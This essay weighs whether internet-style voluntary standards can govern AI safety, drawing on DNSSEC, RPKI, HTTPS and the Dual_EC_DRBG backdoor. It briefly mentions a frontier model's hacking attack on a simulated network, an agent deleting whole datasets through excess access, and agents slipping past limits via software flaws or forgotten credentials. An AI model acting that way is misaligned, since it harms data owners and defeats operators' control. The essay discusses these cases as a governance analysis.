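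Clark's slogan comes from a July 1992 meeting at which the engineers revolted against their own leaders. The Internet Activities Board had recommended considering an OSI protocol as a replacement for IP, and Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance and says the board provoked the revolt by choosing it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

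### A light touch, with exceptions

The US government remained the internet's main backer into the 1990s. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the central network that connected the others, encouraged private companies to build their own networks, and privatised its network in 1995. Officials paid for research and were among the first customers, but mostly left technical decisions to engineers. Vermeer suggests this may be a best case for a partnership led by the private sector.

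In July 1997 the Clinton White House made this habit official policy in the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid "undue restrictions" on online business, keep any necessary law minimal and predictable, and let private bodies organise technical standards where possible. One motive was to head off other countries' internet taxes and licensing rules before they became established. In the White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), President Clinton told the Commerce Department to support private standards and to help make the governance of domain names "private and competitive".

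The Framework was less hands-off than its reputation suggests. It said that self-regulation might not be enough to keep electronic payments sound, and warned that if industry failed to protect privacy, the administration would reconsider its approach. The administration was also promoting "key recovery" for encryption, in which someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. It called this voluntary and market-driven, but it also controlled exports of strong encryption.

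Domain names were another exception. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The root, at the top of the system, is a short file that lists every ending, such as .com or .uk, and where to look up the names under it. For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, managed the list under government contracts. In January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of eight of the 12 secondary root servers and asked them to take their copy of the file from his computer instead of the official one, and all eight did. The White House made him reverse the change about a week later. The episode showed that engineers could redirect the root by email, but would back down when the government objected.

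Later that year the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California, took over the job under an agreement with the Commerce Department. The department still had to approve every change to the root file until its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

The dispute over .xxx tested how private this arrangement was. In June 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with ICM Registry, a company that wanted to run .xxx as a domain for pornography. American conservative groups organised a campaign against it. In August the Commerce Department, which had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails, wrote to ICANN asking for more time to hear objections. Other governments were unhappy too. The board rejected the contract in 2006 and again in 2007. ICM appealed to an independent panel, which ruled two to one in 2010 that ICANN had not applied its own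 policy neutrally and fairly. The board approved .xxx in March 2011, although several governments still opposed it. The Commerce Department never formally vetoed the domain, but its control of the root made its letter hard for ICANN to ignore.

### Why the early protocols trusted everyone

Engineers designed the DNS in 1983 without a reliable way for computers to detect forged answers. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), from 1989, has a similar weakness. Networks use it to announce which addresses they can reach, and neighbouring networks accept these announcements without verifying them. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company, while trying to block YouTube within the country, announced itself worldwide as the route to YouTube, and the site went offline for about two hours. The original web protocol, HTTP, sent pages unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or alter them.

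The designers were connecting a small number of universities and defence contractors whose staff mostly knew one another. The government-funded backbone did not carry commercial traffic until 1992, so there was little to steal. The list of the designers' goals in Clark's 1988 paper gives high priority to keeping communication going when part of the network fails, and does not include security.

Government policy added to the security problems that market failure caused. US law classified strong encryption as a munition, and US companies could not freely export products that contained it until about 2000. Vermeer finds that these controls also slowed the use of encryption inside the United States. The controls led engineers to write deliberately weak "export-grade" options into standards, and security researchers were still finding vulnerabilities caused by such options in 2023.

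### Domain names: 7 per cent after two decades

The IETF published DNSSEC, its first security fix for the DNS, in 1997 and a workable version in 2005. The owner of a domain signs its records with a cryptographic key. The registry one level up, such as the one for .com, publishes a fingerprint of that key and signs the fingerprint with its own key. This repeats at each level up to the root, which ICANN and its partners signed in 2010. The computer that looks up the name can then check the whole chain of signatures.

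By 2025, about 36 per cent of lookups went through a computer that checked signatures, but only 7 per cent of domains had a complete chain to check, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. As CircleID points out, people often quote the higher figure as the adoption rate, though it mostly reflects which lookup service an internet provider uses, while the lower figure reflects domain owners' choices.

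Most domain owners have had little reason to adopt DNSSEC. Setting it up can involve several companies and manual steps, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable. Visitors do not notice whether a domain has it, and the major browsers do not check. Financial incentives have helped in some places. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that in the Netherlands, where the national registry offered them, about 60 per cent of .nl domains had DNSSEC by early 2023. At about that time, some 7 million .com domains had it, or between 4 and 5 per cent.

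Several national registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, have automated the process. The registry for .com, which has 159 million names, needs ICANN's approval to do so. ICANN, a private governing body, has therefore been one of the obstacles to a security standard written by another private body, the IETF. The IETF has now published guidelines meant to make ICANN's approval easier to get.

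### Routing: many signatures, fewer checks

The repair for BGP is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the regional address registries began offering in 2011. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks then compare the announcements they receive with these records and drop any that do not match.

The first step has gone well. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that valid records covered 60.3 per cent of routes under IPv4, the older and more common addressing system, in February 2026. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) quotes a figure of 67.4 per cent for all routes on 29 June, from Hurricane Electric, a large network operator. Part of the recent growth came from China, where coverage rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 81 per cent by July. The national registry published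 the records in bulk, as Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes, and most of the largest increases were for networks belonging to the three state-owned carriers. Because so few organisations were involved, China made this progress in about three months, while other countries needed years of persuasion.

Networks have been slower to take the second step, dropping invalid routes. Only 26.6 per cent of APNIC's measurement points were behind networks that did so, and the figure for the Asia-Pacific region was 13.2 per cent. Publishing a record takes little effort and protects the publisher, while a network that filters risks cutting off its own customers by mistake, mainly for the benefit of others. The 26.6 per cent figure probably understates the protection, though. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet, because many of the biggest networks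 do filter.

Another gap in RPKI is that it checks which network a route is said to start from but not the rest of the path, so an attacker can still pretend to be a neighbour of the rightful network. A newer kind of record addresses this by listing each network's legitimate providers. At the end of 2025 only 556 networks had published one, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), compared with more than 52,000 named in the older records.

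### Why HTTPS spread faster

HTTPS encrypts web traffic and lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of a domain. The browser company Netscape created the underlying protocol in the mid-1990s, and the IETF, a standards body, took it over and published its own version in 1999. A website proves its identity with a certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust.

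For years websites used HTTPS mainly for payments and passwords. In 2015 it protected fewer than half of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser. By 2020 it protected 95 to 99 per cent, and the share has stayed in that range since, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. That is far higher than the 7 per cent of domains that use DNSSEC, though the two figures are not directly comparable because counting page visits gives more weight to big sites.

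HTTPS spread partly because it works for a single website and its visitors even if nobody else adopts it. It also became cheap when Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates automatically at the end of 2015. Finally, browser makers pressed websites to adopt it. Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014. Chrome then labelled all plain HTTP sites "Not Secure" in 2018, tried HTTPS first for addresses typed without a prefix from 2021, and offered an optional warning before insecure pages from 2022 (Decipher, *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing*, 2025). *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gave websites a year's notice that the warning would become standard. The warning became standard in October 2026 (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026).

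Free certificates and browser pressure arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Website owners would have resented the label more if certificates had still cost money. But the owner of a neglected website has little reason to install even a free certificate unless a warning is driving visitors away.

Browser makers can also punish certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates that somebody used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually reject certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, because Symantec had repeatedly issued them improperly. Symantec sold its certificate business that year.

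This power is still growing. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that certificate authorities had until 15 March 2027 to stop using keys based on P-256, an elliptic curve that NIST had standardised. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on such a key. Simons (2026), in *Chrome will start showing a full-page warning for some websites in March*, notes that the decision came shortly after the US government raised an alarm about a threat to digital security systems. Google, a private company, set the deadline and the penalty, but it relied on a government agency's choice of algorithms, recommending that new certificates come from authorities that follow the NSA's list.

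| Standard | Who could penalise a holdout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET | ARPA, by cutting off the connection | Contractors had to switch from January 1983 |
| DNSSEC | Nobody; some registries offered money | 7% of domains in 2025 |
| RPKI | Networks that drop invalid routes | 67% of routes in June 2026, but far less filtering |
| HTTPS | Browser makers, with warnings and distrust | 95–99% of Chrome page visits since 2020 |
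| Do Not Track | Nobody | Abandoned in 2019 |

The penalties in the table all came from organizations that controlled something others needed, which was a funder's network in 1983 and a popular browser from about 2011. None came from the IETF or the W3C. Ordinary websites first faced serious pressure to use Netscape's protocol nearly 20 years after it appeared. The browser makers acted partly out of self-interest, since people who feel unsafe online use browsers and search engines less. No comparable group of companies had both the power and the motive to push DNSSEC.

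### The IETF refuses to build in wiretaps

The standards bodies have also clashed with governments that wanted less security. Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap calls with a court order. When phone calls began to move onto the internet, some members of an IETF working group on telephone equipment asked whether their standard should include features for wiretapping. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss it, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington in 1999. In a show of hands, few strongly supported the idea and many opposed it, but a sizeable share of attendees abstained.

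The IETF (2000) announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804) that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Wiretapping laws differ from country to country, and an international body is poorly placed to satisfy them all. A hidden way to listen in also makes a protocol more complicated and therefore easier to break, and someone has to secure that access. The police could already tap unencrypted traffic with ordinary network tools, and the IETF saw no engineering solution that would let them read messages users had properly encrypted themselves.

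The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, because its members disagreed and it could not control how people used its protocols. Vermeer writes that the IETF turned down a request from the US government, in what seems to be the same episode. According to the IETF, the question came from its participants, though the law was clearly part of the context.

Wiretapping continued after the IETF's refusal, and the design work fell to companies and other standards bodies. In October 2004 Cisco, the largest maker of internet routers, published its own design for lawful interception as an RFC, in which the IETF's steering group noted that this was one vendor's architecture and not an IETF standard. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it refused, wrote the document with two others. Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, recommended it to network operators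 when US regulators were extending the wiretapping law to broadband and internet telephone companies.

Later events supported the IETF's technical argument that if a security system has a vulnerability, someone will probably exploit it eventually. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several American telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance, gaining some of the access that the law had given the government.

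### A back door in a NIST standard

NIST's worst failure as a standards agency involved a random number generator. Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which mathematicians have defined a way to add points together and so to multiply a point by a whole number. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. To produce output, it does the following:

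1. It multiplies P by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret, *t*.
2. It multiplies Q by *t* and outputs the horizontal coordinate of that point, minus the first 16 bits.

Most people can't practically work backwards from the output to *t*. But suppose whoever picked the points set P = *d*Q and kept the number *d*. An eavesdropper who knows *d* can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover the point *t*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*t*Q) = *t*(*d*Q) = *t*P. The horizontal coordinate of *t*P is the generator's next secret, which lets the eavesdropper calculate all its later output.

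Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated this publicly in August 2007. They showed that about 32 bytes of output would be enough, but could not tell whether anyone knew *d*. NIST's standard did not explain how the points were chosen. NIST left the generator in place for another six years.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. The *New York Times* linked this work to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it dropped it from the draft of its revised standard. Reuters had meanwhile reported that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency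 held *d*, but few cryptographers now doubt that it designed the generator as a back door.

The weakness later became useful to others besides the NSA. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. The intruder most likely knew the *d* matching the new Q, which would have let them decrypt traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

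Public review found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year of the standard's publication. But no one had both the authority and the will to act on the finding, since NIST relied on the NSA for advice and the NSA had an interest in keeping the generator unchanged. US law still required NIST to consult the NSA when setting security standards for federal computers. In July 2014 a panel of outside experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

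## Does the internet precedent apply to AI safety?

The argument from the internet has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Voluntary standards governed the internet well.
2. AI resembles the internet in the respects that made those standards work.
3. Voluntary standards can therefore govern AI safety.

The first premise is true if "well" means that almost any device can connect to almost any other. It is weaker if "well" includes security, because engineers published fixes for domain names and routing long ago and much of the internet still doesn't use them. A defender can fairly reply that the internet became enormously useful anyway, and that the alternative governments preferred never worked properly, but this reply makes the argument depend more on the second premise. The world could tolerate losing YouTube for two hours and patching the routing system afterwards. Whether it can treat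 AI the same way depends on what happens when AI fails and who bears the losses.

### Two firms, a protocol and a test

Suppose two firms must each choose a protocol for their AI agents. Each gains 5 if they choose the same one and 1 if they do not.

| | Firm B uses X | Firm B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses X** | 5 each | 1 each |
| **Firm A uses Y** | 1 each | 5 each |

Once both firms use X, a firm that switches to Y alone cuts its payoff from 5 to 1. Neither wants to switch, so nobody has to enforce the standard.

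The same incentives can also keep both firms on a worse standard. If Y were more secure, and worth 7 to each firm when both used it, the first firm to switch would still get only 1 until the other followed. Both might stay with X for years. ARPA avoided this problem in 1983 by cutting off anyone who kept the old protocol.

Now suppose a firm is deciding whether to test a model for dangerous hacking abilities before releasing it. Testing the model and fixing what the test finds would cost 3. This would prevent expected harm of 2 to the firm itself, such as repair bills and lost business, and of 6 to outsiders. The total benefit to society would be 8, but the firm would pay 3 to save 2, so it skips the test whatever the other firm does.

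A law that made the firm pay for 2 of the 6 would reverse that choice.

| Outside harm the firm must pay for | Loss the firm avoids by testing | Cost of the test | Firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | +5 |

Any liability above 1 would change the firm's decision, so the law does not have to make the firm pay for all the harm.

Writing the test into a voluntary standard changes these numbers only if it makes testing cheaper, which it might well do. If a shared method and shared software brought the cost below 2, the firm would test voluntarily, much as free certificates helped HTTPS to spread. A safety institute that tests models at public expense also lowers the firm's cost, and it can make a bad model expensive for its developer by publishing the results. Neither approach needs legal powers. But sometimes the expensive part is acting on the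 results, such as by delaying a release or removing a profitable feature, and a better test method does not reduce that cost.

### Customers, reputation and insurance

The example leaves out several things that push real firms towards safety. Customers may pay more for a tested model, and an extra 2 in revenue would have the same effect on the firm as liability for 2. This incentive works when the customers are the people at risk, as when a company's AI agent deletes its database, but not for hacking, which mostly harms other people.

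Concern for their reputation can give AI firms a reason to prevent some harm to strangers, if people can trace the harm to a particular model. This is difficult with hacking, because hackers rarely say which model they used. A disaster at one firm could also damage the whole industry. That gives competitors a reason to press each other to be careful, though each would still prefer that the others pay for the precautions.

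An insurer can require tests before it agrees to cover a firm, and it can act faster than a court. But it covers only what the firm would have to pay, so if the firm owes outsiders nothing for the harm it causes them, the insurer has no financial reason to care about that harm either. Insurance therefore makes liability work better but is a poor substitute for it.

Liability works badly for rare disasters. Suppose that the 6 is really a 1-in-100 chance of harm worth 600, and that the firm could pay only 50 of that before going bankrupt. Even full liability adds only 0.5 to its expected costs. The test would cost the firm 3 and save it 2.5, so the firm skips it again. This is a reason for some governments to require safety measures in advance for the most dangerous products, instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

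The example also leaves out the race between developers. If a competitor can release its model while the first firm is still testing, the test costs more than 3. An agreement that every developer will test removes this extra cost, and a voluntary standard is a natural way to write one. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) discusses common safety standards for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and suggests learning from the payments industry how to turn broad objectives into defined requirements and common tests. Payment cards may be a better precedent than internet protocols, because card networks can penalise businesses that ignore their security rules.

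### Four older technologies

Vermeer, writing for RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with four technologies that governments have already tried to govern. The table gives his ratings.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
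| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI and the internet are both information technologies with non-physical products, and both were developed mainly for civilian purposes. The key difference for Vermeer is that the internet posed no overt risk to human safety or national security when it began, whereas AI has been associated with such risks from the start. He therefore recommends the internet model only for AI that poses minimal risks. Even then, he thinks using it depends on whether the private sector can form communities that govern themselves by consensus.

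Much AI probably meets this condition, including software that sorts photographs or drafts routine letters. Frontier models don't, as Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network showed in July 2026. In 2024, Vermeer could reasonably say that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones, but governments now have much more detail, at least for hacking.

Vermeer suggests the nuclear precedent for AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The precedent fits the training of frontier models fairly well, because training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but it fits a finished model less well, because anyone who has the file can copy it. He cites encryption as a warning about trying to control such files. Determined users got strong encryption despite American export controls, and there is some evidence that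 the controls cost American software companies sales.

Genetic engineering offers more support for voluntary governance than the internet does. In the early 1970s biologists worried that modified microbes might give people cancer, and many leading researchers voluntarily stopped some of their experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research should continue under restrictions. American guidelines reflected their recommendations the same year. The scientists had limited their own research to protect outsiders, which the firm in the example above would not do.

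They were a fairly small community with shared values, and they kept the discussion to technical questions of safety. Later attempts at restraint, which involved more people and more money, went worse. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created gene-edited babies, against Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. The AI industry looks more like this second case. Vermeer notes that even many of the people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it.

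For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he recommends partnerships between government and industry, as in genetic engineering, and names NIST as one of the bodies trusted enough to run them. He wrote this before the leadership changes at the US center and the reported pause in its publications. If he is right that such a body's usefulness depends on trust, those events matter more than the center's lack of legal powers.

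### Influence without a root

In *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (April 2026), Pyzyk, who advises investors on AI policy, makes a different argument for standards, mainly concerned with American influence. Washington's early funding of the internet and control of its root gave it influence over a network that other countries needed. It has no such position in AI, because private companies built the leading systems. In Pyzyk's view, the Trump administration has tried to make up for this by force, for example by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models.

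Pyzyk would rather see the government lead on standards, and thinks it is in a good position to do so. The US center has begun work on agents, and the main American standards organisation runs the secretariat of the principal international committee on AI standards. But other countries will not adopt American standards if they expect Washington to bully the companies behind them. Pyzyk compares the dispute with Anthropic to the .xxx affair, which gave Russia and China an argument for moving internet governance away from the United States. (Pyzyk's claim that the Bush administration "blocked" .xxx is too strong.)

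Influence is a good reason for the United States to take part in standards work, but it is a separate goal from safety. American companies could profit for decades from a protocol that connects dangerous models. The influence Pyzyk admires also depended on government contracts, not just voluntary standards. Pyzyk wants to strengthen the US center as well, so the argument offers little support for replacing it.

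Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, and Mallik Tatipamula of the telecoms company Ericsson want to copy the internet's institutions more directly. In CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, they call for an "IETF for AI", with neutral registries to manage identifiers for models and agents. They worry that AI is splitting into incompatible systems under a few large companies. They also want AI to recover from errors as TCP recovers from lost packets, perhaps with backup agents.

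TCP solves a very different problem from AI safety. It numbers the data it sends, and the receiving computer acknowledges what arrives, so the sender can tell when something is missing. A model's false answer produces no such signal, and a backup agent that runs on the same model may repeat the mistake.

A more basic objection is that AI has no equivalent of the internet's root. In the comments on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld argues that everyone who wants domain names to work everywhere needs the same root, so whoever controls it has power over everyone else. But someone who dislikes the rules for an AI model, he argues, can copy an open one, retrain it and run it independently. Chris McElroy, who wrote the article, asks whether technical governance is relevant if companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta do not need to interoperate.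 Their chatbots can compete without exchanging messages, which networks must do to form an internet.

In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID), Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society, adds a political difference between the two. The internet's pioneers wanted "one world, one Internet", but he doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most governments want a choice of suppliers, and many see having their own AI as a way to protect their language and culture. Mok would still like AI governance to make decisions from the bottom up, as internet governance does. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, had earlier asked for civil society and poorer countries to have a say from the beginning. Both proposals would make AI governance fairer, but neither gives developers a stronger reason to test their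 models.

The lack of a root seriously weakens the second premise and is also a problem for regulators. Datysgeld thinks governments can still act on the supply of computing power, the large distribution platforms and their own purchasing, but that none of these will remove models already on people's computers. This makes testing open-weight models before release especially valuable.

### AI agents do need to connect

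The objection is weaker for AI agents. A chatbot without tools can only tell its user which steps to take, but an agent takes them itself, so it has to connect to calendars, files and databases that other companies built. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to make these connections, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains. Another protocol, A2A, connects agents to each other. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes such protocols as layers that do different jobs, much like the layers of the internet.

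Companies have taken up this work quickly without being legally required to. The Agentic AI Foundation began in December 2025 to prevent a split into incompatible products. The German software company SAP joined within days because it wanted to take part from the start rather than catch up later, according to Fempel's *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). By October 2026 the foundation had ten projects, including a common format from OpenAI for exchanging requests with different companies' models (EconoTimes, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives*). Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft have also formed a consortium for interoperable agents (iTnews, *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable*). These firms are in much the same position as the two firms choosing a protocol, because each gains by matching the others.

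Pyzyk expects agent protocols to become the closest thing AI has to the internet's directory of names and numbers. That may happen, but AI won't necessarily have a single directory for anyone to control. One core principle of the *ARD Specification*, a protocol for finding agents and tools, is federation, which lets separate directories work together.

The US center launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative will help industry develop standards, promote American leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols, and research the security and identity of agents. NIST says it worries that people will be slow to adopt agents that are unreliable or cannot work together. The safety the initiative covers is therefore mostly security,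 which means making sure an agent acts for its user and not for someone who has hijacked it.

The timing is better for AI agents than it was for the internet. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its risks, it has become hard to change. Engineers already know many of the risks of agents, and the protocols are still easy to change. The July 2026 version of MCP broke with earlier versions in important ways, and nobody could now change TCP/IP that much.

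### What an agent's identity can prove

The most useful safety work on agent protocols concerns identity. A NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes applying existing identity standards to agents inside companies. A company would give each agent its own identity, separate from its employees' identities. When the agent needed a file, another system would issue it a token, a digital pass that specifies what the agent may do. The computer holding the file would check the token before sharing it. A log would record which agent made the request and which person it was working for.

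This limits what an agent can reach and helps people find out who was responsible when something goes wrong, which could matter for liability. In the safety test example, the firm changed its mind once it had to pay for 2 of the outside harm, but a court cannot make a firm pay unless someone can show whose agent caused the damage.

Many users have ignored these standards so far. In August 2026 NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that early users of agents were putting new features before security. People were giving agents their own passwords, or permanent keys that anyone who finds them can use, even though standards for short-lived, narrowly limited tokens already exist. The same month Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*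 (2026). In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens, and in October Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) offered more advice. The history of DNSSEC suggests that good guidance will not be enough unless the secure option is also easy to use.

An agent with a valid identity can still do harm. NIST warns, for example, of an agent that deletes whole datasets because its owner gave it too much access. Even an agent with strict limits may get past them by exploiting a software flaw or finding forgotten credentials. Asking a person to approve each step helps at first, but people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

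Identity standards also give less protection to people outside the company that runs the agent. The NIST project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, though a hospital or small business has most reason to fear these agents. An attacker who runs an open-weight model is unlikely to register it.

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two IETF working groups that deal with automated visitors to websites. One is writing a way for publishers to say whether AI companies may train on their content. It does not try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them, so they could easily be ignored, as Do Not Track requests were. The other group, Web Bot Auth, is developing cryptographic proof of who an automated visitor is, which has better prospects because websites can refuse visitors that offer no proof. A few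 large websites could put pressure on agent developers, much as browser makers put pressure on websites to use HTTPS. Such proof would identify who sent an agent, but it would not show whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power station.

Government agencies, not the protocol bodies, issued the main American guidance on control incidents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that this guidance is meant especially for unreleased agents and those with reduced safeguards. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Victims outside the company bear the 6 in the example, and a protocol for connecting agents gives developers no new reason to pay for a test on their behalf.

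## Why might private standards govern AI better than a regulator?

A voluntary standard that leaves outsiders unprotected can still be the best rule available if a regulator would do worse. Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, make the fullest case that a regulator would.

### Comparing institutions as they are

Mueller and Yoo describe a perfect system for governing AI. It would be accountable to the public, draw on the best experts, give developers precise instructions, adapt quickly to new technology and catch violators cheaply. No institution could do all of this, because the goals conflict. For example, public consultation takes time, detailed instructions go out of date sooner than vague ones, and the people who understand the technology best often have a financial stake in it.

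The case for private standards therefore depends on whether they do better than the other institutions a country could really have. Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" comparison. Rejecting standards because they fall short of the ideal is a mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz named the "nirvana" fallacy in 1969.

The method is sound, but the result depends on which institutions it compares. Mueller and Yoo accept that a complete analysis would cover every combination, but to save space they compare standards mostly with traditional regulation and leave out testing institutes. Some of their main objections to regulators, such as locking in poor designs and taking years to change a rule, hardly apply to a testing institute, which makes no rules. So even if they are right about regulators, they have not shown that a testing institute is unnecessary.

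### Letting standards compete

Their first argument concerns architecture, meaning who decides and how. A regulator that prescribes a design has to get it right, because everyone must then follow it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that would have let American police read messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government gave up within a few years. (Private buyers were free to refuse the chip, so it is better evidence that governments design badly than that their mandates do harm.)

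When standards are voluntary, users can pick the best one. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Standards bodies compete as well. Tim Berners-Lee and other early browser developers set up the W3C after tiring of the IETF's "endless philosophical rat holes". Makers of medical AI or self-driving cars could write their own standards if the general ones did not suit them.

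A regulator could avoid prescribing designs by requiring a result and letting companies decide how to reach it. Mueller and Yoo reply that AI's risks are harder to measure than air pollution, and that a vague rule would frighten small companies that cannot afford specialists. But if nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, a private committee cannot set a meaningful limit either.

They concede that competition may reward the wrong qualities. Wi-Fi won because the people choosing it wanted range and speed. A standard for reducing bias in algorithms may cost a company money without increasing its revenue soon, and companies might take their work to whichever standards body has the weakest requirements.

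Mueller and Yoo's main remedy is the threat of regulation. If private governance visibly fails, legislators may step in, so companies have a reason to adopt demanding standards first. They cite a 2000 study by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, which found that American firms cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members and regulation was therefore more likely. Existing laws on negligence and discrimination add some pressure. Mueller and Yoo also expect a public backlash against any company that picks a lax standard when academics and civil society have written a stricter one.

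All these pressures depend on outsiders knowing what companies are doing. The researchers could study toxic emissions because a 1986 federal law makes firms report them. Mueller and Yoo accept that the government should keep monitoring the industry. For dangerous capabilities, that means someone outside the companies has to test the models. The threat must also be believable. Mueller and Yoo cite the second Trump administration's hostility to regulatory agencies as a reason to prefer a system that costs the government less, but that hostility also gives companies less to fear.

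### Who knows enough to write the rules

The second argument is that the best experts work in industry. Mueller and Yoo report salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates in AI, far more than agencies can pay. Even a well-staffed agency would struggle to understand every use of AI, since cars and hospitals require different knowledge. Engineers in companies see failures firsthand, and a company that has helped to write a standard is more likely to make a real effort to follow it. Standards committees can also include civil society, which matters because people writing a benchmark for bias have to decide how much bias is acceptable.

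This is a good argument against one agency regulating all of AI, but a weaker one against an institute that needs specialists in only a few dangers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central regulator but notes that the American and British institutes had, by most accounts, found able staff willing to work in government.

Mueller and Yoo concede that companies can capture private standard-setting. A large company can steer a standard towards its own patents or towards requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. It can also employ full-time standards staff, while a charity may struggle to send anyone to meetings. Mueller and Yoo reply that regulators have the same problem. One study they cite found that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest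 groups did. They add that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and can limit one another's influence. That may work for interoperability standards, but none of these businesses obviously gains from an expensive test that delays a new model.

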